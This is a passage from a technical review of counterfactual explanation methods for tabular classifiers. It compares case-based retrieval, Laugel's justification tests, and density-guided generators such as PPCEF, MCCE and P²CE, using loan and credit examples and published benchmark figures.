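Smyth and Keane also made the validity check stricter for datasets with more than two classes. Suppose a wine-quality model puts a query in class 3, and the explanation case pairs a class 3 wine with a class 6 wine. If the model puts the new row in class 5, the 2020 method accepts it because the class has changed. The newer method rejects it because the explanation case's second wine is in class 6, and a different result suggests that the analogy doesn't hold.

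They tested the new version on ten datasets, this time with a gradient-boosted classifier, which combines many decision trees. Coverage rose above 80% in every dataset once k was large enough, and was on average almost twice that of the earlier technique with adaptation. Distances were about a third of those from the version without an adaptation step. Relative distance here compares the new counterfactual with the pair that served as its template, so the values are not directly comparable with those from 2020.

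The variety of features in the counterfactuals also tripled on average, but it varied widely between datasets. Across all of its counterfactuals, the method changed more than 80% of the features in the Abalone data but at most 30% in a credit dataset. Using between 10 and 20 explanation cases worked well in every dataset, and the trends were similar when three differences were allowed instead of two.

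The comparison also casts doubt on whether the earlier 94% generalises. If the new version almost doubled the old one's coverage, the old one can have covered little more than half of the queries on average. Changes in the later experiment could explain the drop. It used more datasets, a different classifier and the stricter check, and it limited the number of stored pairs to twice the number of queries. It also took replacement values from records near the pair's second member rather than near the query, as the original technique did. Coverage evidently depends on such choices, so the 94% is better read as a result for five datasets under favourable settings than as a property of the method.

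Smyth and Keane compared their method only with its own predecessor. They consider a comparison with optimisation methods such as Wachter's worthwhile, but left it out mostly because those methods cannot guarantee values that occur in the data. *NICE* makes some of that comparison in tests on 40 datasets. Neither of the two case-based papers showed the counterfactuals to users.

### A second count

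Warren, Smyth and Keane (2022), in *"Better" Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, did a narrower count on seven datasets. Earlier experiments had suggested that people learn more from differences in categories, such as gender, than in continuous quantities. They therefore looked for real counterfactuals in which at least one of the differing features was categorical. They treated values of a continuous feature as matching if they differed by no more than a fifth of a standard deviation.

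| Dataset | Records | Features | With a 2-difference counterfactual | With a 3-difference counterfactual | With a 5-difference counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood alcohol | 4,748 | 5 | 27.4% | 96.3% | 0% |
| Contraceptive choice | 1,425 | 9 | 73.7% | 94.5% | 96.8% |
| Cleveland heart | 303 | 13 | 0% | 0% | 30.8% |
| Credit | 690 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 20 | 0% | 0.3% | 10.8% |
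| Horse colic | 300 | 26 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Thyroid | 2,753 | 28 | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |

These percentages are the counts divided by the number of records, so they are shares of people or animals, not of pairs. Real counterfactuals are common in the top two datasets. Nearly three quarters of the contraceptive records have one with exactly two differences, even though the count leaves out pairs that differ only in continuous features. No record in the other five datasets has such a counterfactual.

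Warren and colleagues found no link between the number of categorical features and the supply of such counterfactuals. The thyroid and contraceptive datasets have almost the same proportion of categorical features (22 of 28 and 7 of 9) but opposite results. The total number of features fits the results better, since the two datasets with a good supply have the fewest features. Seven datasets are too few to establish this pattern, but we would expect it from a fixed two-feature limit.

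The limit may also be slightly too strict, since Warren and colleagues cite later user studies in which people preferred two or three differences. Raising the limit from two to three differences increases the share of records from about a quarter to almost all in the blood-alcohol data, but barely changes it in the German credit data.

Because categorical counterfactuals were so scarce, Warren and colleagues made them from numerical ones. One version labels each changed value "high" or "low" relative to the dataset's median. This can erase the difference it is supposed to explain, because weights of 100 kg and 115 kg both become "high". Average coverage was about 39% when every difference had to survive the relabelling and about 80% when only one had to. Another version avoids this problem by labelling the counterfactual's value "higher" or "lower" than the query's. A person then learns the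 direction of the change but no longer sees a numerical value, whether real or computed.

### Later case-based work

Most later methods in this line also start from a real record but do not return it unchanged. *DisCERN* (2021) builds counterfactuals from nearest unlike neighbours. It uses feature-importance tools such as SHAP to find the smallest set of changes, whereas Keane and Smyth use a stored pair to choose the features. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) describes a second use for explanation cases, generating extra rows to train a model, and reports good results with two-difference counterfactuals. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) introduces a method that gives several similar cases the same explanation, so users can see a pattern across predictions.

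Case-based methods have remained a small minority of counterfactual methods. Warren and colleagues cite a review that found about five among more than 100. Aryal and Keane (2024) write in *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys* that there may be more than 150 counterfactual methods in total.

Aryal and Keane study semi-factuals, which describe a change that would not have altered the decision. If Mary and Sally were both refused a loan and Sally had a much higher credit score, Mary can learn that she would have been refused even with a score like Sally's. KLEOR, one of the oldest techniques for finding semi-factuals, first finds the query's nearest unlike neighbour and then picks the record from the query's own class that is most similar to that neighbour. Both are complete real records. Aryal and Keane compared eight semi-factual methods on seven datasets and found that a method did not need to use a counterfactual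 as a guide in this way to get the best results.

Some researchers still prefer to show the complete real record. In *When to Explain?*, Bayrak and Bach (2022) object to Keane and Smyth's remedy, arguing that explanations built on synthetic data "may be open to dispute" where they affect people, animals or nature. Their system stores only real pairs and drops the limit of two features. It explains a record if a record of the other class lies within a given radius. This radius is the first record's average distance to its nearest neighbours, capped at the average radius for the whole dataset.

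This rule finds many more usable real cases than the two-feature limit does. In a dataset on Algerian forest fires with 243 records and 11 features, 137 records (56%) had a real counterfactual within the radius. Some of these pairs may differ in most of their features, so the higher figure comes partly from a looser sparsity requirement. Bayrak and Bach show the differences in a bar chart to make them easier to understand.

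Keane and Smyth think the remaining 44% of cases don't need an explanation, because a record with no unlike neighbour nearby is probably far from the decision boundary. That is reasonable for one of their examples, a system that warns patients who are close to obesity. It is less reasonable for lending, because an applicant who misses the threshold by a wide margin may want an explanation as much as one who narrowly misses it.

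The simplest approach, returning the nearest unlike neighbour unchanged, was still in use in 2025. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses it because the counterfactual is then always a realistic case. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes it as a baseline that NICE improves on.

A real record is not a valid counterfactual if the model gives it the same prediction as the query. The formula in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* selects the nearest training record whose label differs from the model's prediction for the query. But labels record what actually happened, and a model can get them wrong. For a refused applicant, the formula could select a past applicant who repaid a loan but whom the model would also have refused. Keane and Smyth's method catches such errors by running the final row through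 the model.

In Bayrak and Bach's forest-fire data, some pairs have identical values on every feature but different labels, so the bar chart of their differences is empty. A model that always gives the same output for the same input must give both records the same prediction, so neither can be a counterfactual for the other.

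## Laugel's test for counterfactuals with no real case behind them

Running a row through the model shows whether the prediction changes, but not whether any training data supports the new prediction. A classifier assigns a class to every possible row, including rows unlike any it was trained on, so a search for the nearest row with a different prediction can end in a region where the training data doesn't support the prediction. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) defines what it means for a counterfactual to have a real case behind it and introduces two tests of how often counterfactuals lack one.

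Laugel and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models trained on two features from the iris flower measurements. Both models classified 78% of the test flowers correctly. The random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, had a small square of one class deep inside the region of another. The support vector machine assigned a class to a whole corner of the plot that contained no training flowers. Such guesses do little harm in prediction, because a model is supposed to generalise to new cases. But a physician who relies on a diagnostic tool may get an explanation that no medical case supports, which Laugel and colleagues call useless, if not very dangerous.

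### A pocket in a small forest

Suppose the lender from the earlier examples replaces its formula with a forest of three trees that uses only income and savings. The forest accepts an applicant if at least two trees do. All three trees accept incomes above 60,000. Tree A also accepts incomes between 30,000 and 34,000, because its training sample included an unusual borrower who earned 32,000, had savings of 2,000 and repaid the loan. Tree B also accepts savings between 8,000 and 9,000, because of another borrower who earned 50,000, had savings of 8,500 and repaid.

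| | Income | Savings | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 32,000 | 7,000 | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Slightly more savings | 32,000 | 8,500 | Accept | Accept | Refuse | **Accept** |
| Even more savings | 32,000 | 9,500 | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Much higher income | 61,000 | 7,000 | Accept | Accept | Accept | **Accept** |

A search for the closest counterfactual would return savings of a little over 8,000, which is valid and requires only a small change to one feature. But nobody in the data has both that income and those savings, and the forest accepts the combination only because the quirks of two trees overlap there. If the applicant saved 9,500 instead, the forest would refuse them again.

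Copying values from real records does not prevent this. Keane and Smyth's method could copy the second borrower's savings of 8,500, and the new row would pass the model's check.

### Justified counterfactuals

Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training record without crossing the decision boundary. For a model f, the path from a training record a to a counterfactual e is a continuous function h with h(0) = a, h(1) = e and f(h(t)) = f(e) for every t between 0 and 1. In the forest, every path from the pocket to the accepted applicants with incomes above 60,000 passes through rows that the forest rejects. A counterfactual in the pocket is therefore unjustified, while one with an income of 61,000 is justified as long as the data contain a correctly accepted applicant with an income above 60,000.

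The path links the counterfactual to the data, not to the query, so it is not a plan for the applicant to follow. The rows along it do not have to describe realistic people.

Some models cannot have pockets. With the lender's original formula, the score on a straight line between two accepted applicants lies between their scores, so it never drops below 20. Such a line connects the point that Wachter's method computed, with 4.67 years in the job and a score of 20, to the real applicant who scored 38. Logistic regression also bases its decision on a weighted sum, so the same argument applies. A one-nearest-neighbour model gives each point the class of the closest training record. That record remains the closest along a straight line from the point to the record, so the prediction does not change.

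### The local risk test

A researcher can query a black-box model only at individual points, so they cannot check a continuous path. Laugel and colleagues therefore replace the path with a chain of points that all receive the same prediction, each less than a small distance ε (epsilon) from the next. If ε is too large, the chain can skip over a region where the prediction differs. In the forest, a single step of 29,000 in income would connect the pocket to the real applicants, but steps of 1,000 would not.

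Their local risk test looks for unjustified points around a query:

1. Find the closest training record that the model correctly puts in the other class. Draw a ball around the query that just reaches this record. The record is itself a justified counterfactual, so a search has little reason to look further away.
2. Sample many points evenly from the ball, run them through the model and keep those with the other prediction.
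3. Set ε to the largest distance between any sampled point and its nearest sampled neighbour. Group the kept points and the real record with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that here puts two points in the same cluster whenever a chain of steps shorter than ε links them. All points in the real record's cluster are justified.
4. Check whether the remaining clusters connect to a real record outside the ball. To do so, sample the layer between the ball and the next closest correctly classified record of the other class, and link the new points to the old clusters. Continue with wider layers until every cluster has either reached a real record or stopped growing. A cluster that is still growing when the training records run out counts as unjustified.

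For each query, the test determines whether the ball contains any unjustified points and what share of the sampled counterfactual points are unjustified. Laugel and colleagues average both results over ten runs.

The test's accuracy depends on the number of samples. With too few, it can miss a small pocket, or miss a narrow corridor that would have justified a pocket. The test is meant for data with few features. Even the 13 features of the Boston housing data make dense sampling hard, since a grid with ten values per feature would need ten trillion points.

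### Testing three methods

The second test, called vulnerability evaluation, checks whether counterfactual methods return unjustified points. It uses only queries for which more than a quarter of the sampled counterfactual points were unjustified. A method produces a counterfactual for each query, and the researchers search outwards from that counterfactual, in the same layered way, for a real record that justifies it.

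Laugel and colleagues tested three methods. Growing Spheres samples points in ever wider layers around the query until the prediction changes. HCLS searches within a maximum distance of the query for the point that the model most confidently puts in the other class. LORE is designed to change as few features as possible. It normally returns rules, so they modified it to return individual points.

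The datasets were iris, an artificial set of two interlocking crescents ("half-moons"), Boston house prices, and ProPublica's data on reoffending. The model was a forest of 200 trees, with a support vector machine as an alternative on the Boston data.

| Data and model | Queries with unjustified points nearby | Average unjustified share | HCLS: justified | Growing Spheres: justified | LORE: justified |
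|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, forest | 41% | 0.05% | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons, forest | 37% | 7.0% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Boston, forest | 63% | 16.0% | 86% | 84% | 100% |
| Boston, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| Reoffending, forest | 81% | 26.6% | 94% | 94% | 98% |

The first two columns of results cover all test cases, and the last three cover only the high-risk queries.

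The rates of 29% to 81% include every query for which the test finds even one unjustified point nearby. The average unjustified share is much lower and is a better guide to the danger. The share varies a lot between queries. In the reoffending data, its standard deviation is 30.8 percentage points, which is larger than its average. Laugel and colleagues suspect that queries far from the decision boundary are more exposed because their balls are larger.

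On the Boston and reoffending data, at least 84% of the counterfactuals were justified. A point picked at random from the sampled counterfactuals would have been justified less than 75% of the time. The test used only high-risk queries, so the failure rate across all queries is probably lower, although Laugel and colleagues do not report it.

The lowest scores, 63%, come from the iris dataset, where the published figures are inconsistent. The test set contains at most 45 flowers, so a single high-risk flower, with an unjustified share above 25%, would have raised the average above 0.5%. The reported average is 0.05%, so there could not have been any high-risk flowers. If that figure is a fraction, meaning 5%, a few flowers could have qualified, but the 63% would still be based on very little data.

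A companion workshop paper, *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019), reports the failure rate across all queries in a small problem. The researchers deliberately set a parameter of a support vector machine so that the model formed pockets in the two-feature iris data, and 17.8% of the counterfactuals did not connect to a training record. This shows that the failure can be common under unfavourable settings, but not how often it happens with a carefully tuned model.

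The share of queries with unjustified points nearby depends on the model. On the same Boston data, it was 63% with the forest and 29% with the support vector machine. The group's follow-up study, *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019), confirmed that the learning algorithm has a large effect and found that methods can reduce the risk by looking further from the query. This fits the results for LORE, which accepts a longer distance in exchange for fewer changed features. It is a problem for a search like Wachter's, which looks for the closest point.

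### Justified but still implausible

A counterfactual can have a path to a real record and still lie where data are rare. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, generated points in three clusters and classified a point as positive if its second feature exceeded 6, a rule that leaves no pockets. For queries in the lower right cluster, Growing Spheres changed only the second feature and ended in the upper right corner, where the data-generating process puts almost no points. These counterfactuals are all justified, because a straight line within the positive region connects each one to real data.

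The workshop paper proposes a separate check for this. It finds the nearest correctly classified record of the counterfactual's class, then divides the counterfactual's distance from that record by the record's distance from its own nearest neighbour in the class. The paper calls this ratio "proximity", a term that usually refers to closeness to the query rather than to the data. In one iris example, Growing Spheres scored 0.82 and HCLS 12.98, so the HCLS point was about 13 times as far from the nearest flower as that flower was from its own neighbour. HCLS looks for confident predictions, and a model can be very confident far from any data.

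Laugel and colleagues mention ongoing experiments suggesting that adversarial examples, such as the imperceptibly altered pictures that worried Wachter and colleagues, also meet the definition. If so, a counterfactual can pass the test and still be an adversarial example, which the test seems designed to exclude.

A correctly classified real record is justified by definition, since it needs no path. A nearest unlike neighbour only has to receive the other prediction, which may be wrong. A past applicant whom the model accepts but who defaulted cannot justify a counterfactual, so a lender would have to filter out such records. Both papers conclude that using training records remains necessary for now, although methods that treat the model as a black box often have no access to them.

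### Revised criteria

Later researchers have mostly changed the criterion instead of repeating the two tests. *CARE* (Rasouli and Yu, 2021) made connection to the data one of the goals of the search. Its method first clusters the correctly classified records of each class, then checks whether a candidate would belong to one of the clusters. Adding this goal and a related check for outliers raised the share of connected counterfactuals from 29% to 96% on a census income dataset and from 86% to 100% on the Boston data. But the counterfactuals also changed more features, with the average rising from 1.7 to 3.0 on the income data and from 2.3 to 3.8 on Boston.

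These percentages are not comparable with Laugel's. In Laugel's chains, any point with the right prediction can serve as a step, whereas Rasouli and Yu look only at how real records cluster. A counterfactual in a large accepted region can therefore fail their test if no records lie close to it. An unusual real applicant might fail too, because the clustering algorithm can treat isolated records as noise. Some of the improvement is expected, since the method optimises the measure the experiment reports.

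*CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) requires evidence that the model is reliable near the counterfactual. The method sets aside a fifth of the data and measures how well the model's output fits each held-out record's true class. It then uses the held-out records within a chosen distance of a candidate counterfactual to rule out classes at a given confidence level, such as 90%. The candidate passes only if the desired class is the only one left. If there are no held-out records nearby, as in an empty pocket like the one in the lender's forest, the method cannot rule out any class, so it rejects the candidate.

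They compared this local version with one that used a single confidence threshold for the whole dataset. With a neural network on California housing data, the single threshold did not make the counterfactuals more realistic than taking the closest valid point. Their plausibility score, which comes from an outlier detector, was 0.36 with the single threshold and 0.38 for the closest point. The local version scored 0.72, but its counterfactuals were about ten times as far from the query as the closest ones. Requiring higher confidence therefore did not help by itself, because the model's confidence in an empty region is not supported by data.

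Another recent proposal is for lenders to state the range of values within which a counterfactual holds, so that recipients know how far to trust it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) make this proposal in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, where they prove that a counterfactual is uninformative about the model, in a precise mathematical sense, if the explanation fails under arbitrarily small changes to both the query and the counterfactual. Their example card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, gives a refused applicant the advice to increase their savings to 100 Deutschmarks. The card also states that the advice holds for any higher amount, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account.

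This criterion does not require a real record. A counterfactual in the middle of the forest's pocket would count as informative because small changes do not affect its prediction. But a card for it would have to state that the offer holds only for savings between 8,000 and 9,000 and an income between 30,000 and 34,000, which would give an applicant good reason to question the advice.

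## Generators trained to stay close to the data

A method can avoid searching regions without data by learning which rows are common and accepting only counterfactuals that resemble them. An algorithm still computes the values, so the explanation can be close to real people's records without being one of them.

### A search with a density threshold

In 2020 Artelt and Hammer framed this as a search for the closest point that meets two conditions. The classifier must give the point the desired prediction, and the density of desired-class records around it (how tightly they crowd together) must reach a threshold δ. Artelt and Hammer estimated density with a mixture of bell curves, which works best with few features. When Wielopolski and colleagues tried this method on HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset with 23 features, it returned no counterfactuals.

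PPCEF estimates the density with a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns a simple bell curve into the distribution of the data through a chain of reversible steps. To get the density of a row, it runs the steps backwards to find the matching point on the bell curve, then divides the curve's height there by how much the forward steps stretch the space around that point.

Suppose a one-step flow for savings is x = 4,000 × eᶻ, where z follows the standard bell curve. Savings of 4,000 correspond to z = 0, where the curve has a height of 0.40. Savings of 16,000 correspond to z = 1.39, where the height is 0.15. The step also stretches the scale four times as much at 16,000, which spreads the same number of people over a wider range. The density at 16,000 is therefore only about a tenth of the density at 4,000. With several features and steps f₁ to f_K, a determinant measures the stretch:

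log p(x | y) = log p(z) − Σ log |det ∂fₖ/∂zₖ₋₁|

Here y is the class. Training adjusts the steps to maximize the density of the real records. In the type of flow that Wielopolski and colleagues chose, the step for each feature depends on the features before it. A job tenure of 30 years can therefore have an ordinary density for a 55-year-old and a density near zero for a 19-year-old.

After training, PPCEF freezes the flow and moves the query's values by gradient descent, as Wachter's search does, to lower this loss:

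d(x, x′) + λ × [max(0.5 + ε − c(x′), 0) + max(δ − p(x′ | y′), 0)]

The classifier's probability for the desired class y′ is c(x′), and ε is a small safety margin. Each penalty falls to zero once x′ meets its condition, and from then on only the distance matters. An invented case with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01 shows how the terms interact:

| Point | Distance | Approval probability | Density | Sum of penalties | Loss at λ = 1 | Loss at λ = 100 |
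|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.24 | **0.24** | 24 |
| Closest approved point | 1.2 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.24 | 5.2 |
| Approved point in a denser region | 1.8 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.8 | **1.8** |

At λ = 1 the search would stay at the query, as Wachter's does when λ is too low. At λ = 100 it passes the closest approved point and moves to the denser region. Wielopolski and colleagues saw the same pattern on two datasets, where fewer than half of the counterfactuals were valid at λ = 1 and all were valid at λ = 100. They adopted λ = 100.

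The threshold δ is the median density of the training data. This is strict, because about half of the real records fall below it and would fail the test.

### What the flow achieved

Wielopolski and colleagues compared PPCEF with five other methods on seven datasets, all with numerical features only. With logistic regression as the classifier, 99% or more of PPCEF's counterfactuals passed the density test on every dataset. The share for Wachter's search ranged from 0% to 39%. PPCEF's counterfactuals were usually not much further from the query than Wachter's, and on two datasets they were closer. On images of handwritten digits, stored as 64 columns, PPCEF's counterfactuals were more than three times as far from the query as Wachter's.

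The HELOC results include two other plausibility measures. The local outlier factor compares a row's isolation with that of its neighbours, and values near 1 are normal. The isolation forest score is above 0 for normal rows.

| Method | Passes density test | Local outlier factor | Isolation forest score | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's search | 0% | 265 million | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Keane and Smyth's method | 54% | 1.10 | 0.07 | 2.84 |
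| PPCEF | 100% | 65 million | 0.07 | 0.90 |

PPCEF's counterfactuals get perfect scores on the density test and normal scores from the isolation forest, but their local outlier factors are implausibly large. Duplicate records are a likely cause. If a counterfactual's neighbours are exact copies of one another, the distance between those neighbours is zero, so any row that is not another copy looks infinitely isolated by comparison.

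The average total change in the middle row is 2.84. The features run from 0 to 1, so changing two of them can add at most 2 to the total. The benchmark's version of Keane and Smyth's method therefore often changes more than two features, unlike the original.

PPCEF needs a differentiable classifier, and it performed worse with more complex ones. With a neural network on HELOC, 92% of its counterfactuals were valid. But it is fast because it handles all queries together. With logistic regression, it processed the HELOC test set in 12 seconds, while Wachter's search took almost 27 minutes.

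### MCCE: sampling one feature at a time

Redelmeier, Jullum and colleagues (2021), in *MCCE*, avoid both gradients and neural networks. Their method generates a large number of realistic rows for each query and keeps the ones that work as counterfactuals:

1. Fix the features that the person cannot change, such as age and sex.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the first changeable feature from the fixed ones. Follow the tree to the group of training records that matches the query, and draw a value from that group.
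3. Do the same for the next feature, with a tree that also uses the value just drawn, and continue until the row is complete.
4. Repeat this many times. Discard the rows that the classifier still refuses, and choose among the rest by the number and size of the changes.

For a 22-year-old woman, the method might first draw a job level that is common among young women, then a savings balance that fits her age, sex and new job level. The order of the features matters less than it may seem, because any joint distribution can be split into a chain of this kind. But each tree is only an approximation, and it can group together people who differ in ways it did not capture.

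Redelmeier and colleagues report that, once validity and fixed features were taken into account, MCCE outperformed all the other methods they tested that model the data, and most of those that do not. It did almost as well with a small subset of the training data.

Even strong generators can produce unlikely rows. Kapar, Koenen and Jullum (2025), in *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?*, trained a classifier to tell real rows of a US census dataset from the output of TabSyn, a leading generator of synthetic tables. One of TabSyn's rows described a 17-year-old whose schooling had ended in the seventh or eighth grade, which is true of only 0.7% of the real 17-year-olds. The classifier gave the row a 3.6% probability of being real. Age and education have a correlation of 0.03 in the whole dataset but 0.54 among people aged 20 or under, so a generator can match the overall correlation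 and still produce unrealistic combinations of age and education for teenagers. TabSyn also produced fractional education levels, though the dataset uses only whole numbers.

### P²CE: a grid search with an outlier check

de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026), in *P2CE*, search a grid of permitted values instead of following a gradient. With ten values for each of 21 features, the grid would contain 10²¹ rows. Allowing at most three changes would still leave almost a million. The method therefore uses branch-and-bound, which builds rows one change at a time and abandons a partial row when nothing built from it can be useful.

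The search abandons a partial row if a counterfactual it has already found is at least as good on every measure of cost, or if no further change could bring approval. It uses SHAP values to estimate whether approval is still possible, so it can occasionally discard a good option. It also abandons rows that are implausible according to an isolation forest, which splits the data repeatedly until each record is alone. Unusual records need fewer splits. The search can apply the forest to an unfinished row by following both branches wherever a value is missing. If every way of completing the row would be an outlier, the search drops them all at once.

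In the resulting set of options, none is at least as good as another on all three of average change, largest change and number of changes. Filtering for plausibility during the search matters because a method that first found the options requiring the least change and then removed the outliers could miss a plausible option that requires slightly more.

De Oliveira and colleagues tested the method on 50 people from each of three datasets. They compared it with MAPOCAM, its predecessor without the outlier check, and with a version of DiCE that uses a genetic algorithm. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that were outliers.

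| Dataset and classifier | MAPOCAM | DiCE | P²CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, boosted trees | 4% | 20% | 4% |
| German credit, neural network | 14% | 20% | 5% |
| Taiwanese credit, boosted trees | 13% | 83% | 6% |
| Taiwanese credit, neural network | 11% | 93% | 1% |
| US census, boosted trees | 14% | 90% | 1% |
| US census, neural network | 58% | 87% | 11% |

The outlier check used a more advanced isolation forest, fitted to separate test data and set to treat 5% of the data as outliers. P²CE's outlier rates are therefore mostly close to the roughly 5% expected for real people. But P²CE's filter is also an isolation forest, which favours P²CE in this comparison, and DiCE's search for diverse options pushes some of them towards extreme values.

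One person in the census data worked 30 hours a week. Two of DiCE's four suggestions for reaching the higher income class involved working 97 hours. P²CE's three suggestions were more ordinary: working 52 hours, getting a degree, or working 36 hours with a capital gain of $7,520. All three also required the person to get married. Married graduates are common in the data, so a row describing one is plausible, but getting married is of little use as advice for someone who wants a higher income.

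### Counterfactuals that hold across several models

Counterfactuals in dense regions are also less likely to become invalid if a lender replaces its model before the applicant can act on them. Two equally accurate classifiers can disagree about individual rows, especially where they had few records to learn from.

*Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses density to reduce this risk. Its method, DensityFlow, mixes the real records with random rows spread evenly over the feature space and trains a network to recognise the usual classes plus an extra class, "noise". Where real records of the desired class are common, the network gives that class a much higher score than noise. The difference between the two scores equals the logarithm of the density, plus a constant. A second network learns to move each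 query along a smooth path to a nearby point that has the desired class and a high enough density.

Tan and colleagues checked each counterfactual against seven types of classifier, including random forests, neural networks and nearest-neighbour models. Their validity score is the average share of classifiers that gave the desired prediction.

| Dataset | Best of four earlier methods | DensityFlow without density | DensityFlow |
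|---|---|---|---|
| US census income | 75.2% | 81.5% | 90.1% |
| Reoffending | 61.0% | 64.2% | 72.9% |
| HELOC | 76.5% | 71.8% | 75.7% |
| Blood donation | 50.9% | 49.5% | 66.2% |

Guidance from density added between 4 and 17 percentage points to validity. Replacing the noise method with the local outlier factor also worked, giving a validity of 88.6% on the census data and 69.6% on the blood donation data, the latter higher than DensityFlow's own score. High density does not guarantee that classifiers agree. They disagreed 1.6 to 2 times as much in the sparsest fifth of the data as in the densest fifth, but the rank correlation between low density and disagreement was only about 0.2 on each dataset.

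### Changing the model instead of the explainer

All these methods leave the classifier unchanged. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the classifier so that even a simple search finds more plausible counterfactuals. Each round of training runs a gradient search from some training records and pairs each resulting counterfactual with a real record of the desired class. An extra term in the training loss raises the classifier's score for the real record and lowers it for the counterfactual. Implausible changes gradually stop being enough to cross the decision boundary, so the search has to end closer to real records.

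The method also reuses unfinished counterfactuals to train the classifier. A row that has changed only slightly should keep its original class, so it serves as an adversarial example. This training made the classifiers much harder to fool with small changes.

Altmeyer and colleagues measured implausibility as the average distance from a counterfactual to the records of the desired class. Their method reduced this distance by 10.7% on California housing data and a US credit dataset, and by 10.1% on Taiwanese credit data, compared with an ordinary neural network. It had no significant effect on the census income data or on an artificial dataset with overlapping classes. The researchers suspect that the census data's many categorical features prevented the search from finding enough valid counterfactuals to learn from.

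The method also made valid counterfactuals harder to find. Validity fell from 99% to 68% on the census data and from 100% to 72% on the Taiwanese data. The implausibility figures cover only valid counterfactuals, so part of the improvement on the Taiwanese data could come from losing the difficult cases. The housing result is more convincing because validity stayed at 100%. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that longer searches can restore validity, and that a valid counterfactual is of little use if it is extremely hard to reach. Still, getting no explanation is a real drawback for a refused applicant.

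A 10% reduction may be more impressive than it sounds, since this measure can never reach zero: even a real record is some distance from most others in its class. On a second measure, which compares the whole set of counterfactuals with the set of real records, implausibility fell by 25% to 63% on the same three datasets and by 34% on the census data.

### What the plausibility measures miss

Each of the common plausibility measures can give a good score to a row that describes nobody.

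| Measure | What it calculates | A row that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to neighbours | Average distance to the nearest real records | A real record with one value changed to something that contradicts the rest |
| Local outlier factor | Density around the neighbours divided by density around the row | A row that is as far from its neighbours as they are from each other |
| Autoencoder error | How much a row changes when a network compresses and then restores it | An impossible mix of values that the network happens to restore well |
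| Estimated density | How common such rows are under a model of the data | A value between two real ones, such as 2.32 bedrooms |

Redelmeier and colleagues use five neighbours, Bilkhoo and colleagues use the closest 10% of the desired class, and Altmeyer and colleagues use the whole class. Averaging the distance over a whole class can give a point in empty space a better score than a real record. If the records form a ring, for example, the empty centre has a lower average distance to them than any real record has.

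The formula for the local outlier factor with k neighbours z is:

LOF(x) = (1/k) Σ lrd(z) / lrd(x)

A point's local reachability density (lrd) is roughly one divided by its average distance to its neighbours. *ACE* (2025), which introduces another search method, rejects any candidate with a local outlier factor above 1.5.

Suppose nobody in a country can work before the age of 16, and a dataset contains one person for every possible combination of age and whole years in a job. A 19-year-old with four years in a job cannot exist, but the dataset includes a 19-year-old with three years and a 20-year-old with four, each one step away. Real records are also one step from their nearest neighbours, so the impossible row's distance to the nearest records is normal, and its local outlier factor with k = 2 is exactly 1. An autoencoder, which *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) uses to measure plausibility,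 would probably reconstruct the row about as well as the rows beside it. A smooth density model would also tend to blur the sharp limit at 16.

Explicit rules can catch such cases, but someone has to think of each rule. *FCx* (2026) reports the share of counterfactuals that satisfy logical constraints separately from the local outlier factor. *GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025) includes the distance to neighbours in its loss but also lets users restrict the changes, as DiCE does, because the distance is just an approximation.

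The measures can also reject real people. The median threshold in PPCEF excludes about half of them, and an outlier setting of 5% excludes one in twenty. Tan and colleagues warn that some meaningful cases are rare and that historical data may contain few members of some groups. A method that avoids sparse regions could therefore steer members of a small minority towards the profile of the majority.

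The measures also disagree on which rows are unusual. Tan and colleagues compared their density score with six standard alternatives on four datasets. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put all rows in the same order, ranged from 0.39 to 0.65 for the distance to neighbours and from 0.13 to 0.82 for the one-class support vector machine. Which counterfactual method appears more plausible therefore depends on the measure, and methods tend to do best on the measure they optimise. PPCEF's density test uses the same flow that guided its search, and the benchmark in *CEL* uses the same type of flow, which gives PPCEF an advantage there too.

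### What generation and retrieval each require

A generator needs a second model, enough records to train it, and decisions about thresholds and weights that the applicant never sees. It can fail without any obvious sign, since a poor model of the data may assign a high density to its own mistakes. Retrieving a real record requires only a distance formula and the classifier's predictions, and the record's combination of values has occurred at least once, unless the record contains an error. *ElliCE* (2026) can restrict its counterfactuals to existing data points, and describes these counterfactuals as lying within the data "by construction".

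Unlike a generator, retrieval needs the data to contain a suitable person for every query, and the organisation must be able to show that person's record to someone else. Redelmeier and colleagues object to returning training records on both grounds. A generator can create cases that fall between the people in the data, and MCCE can hold a person's age and sex fixed even if no accepted applicant shares the rest of their profile. PPCEF needs the original records only for training, after which the lender can produce explanations from the flow and the classifier alone.

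## FACE: routes through real cases, and what a person can change

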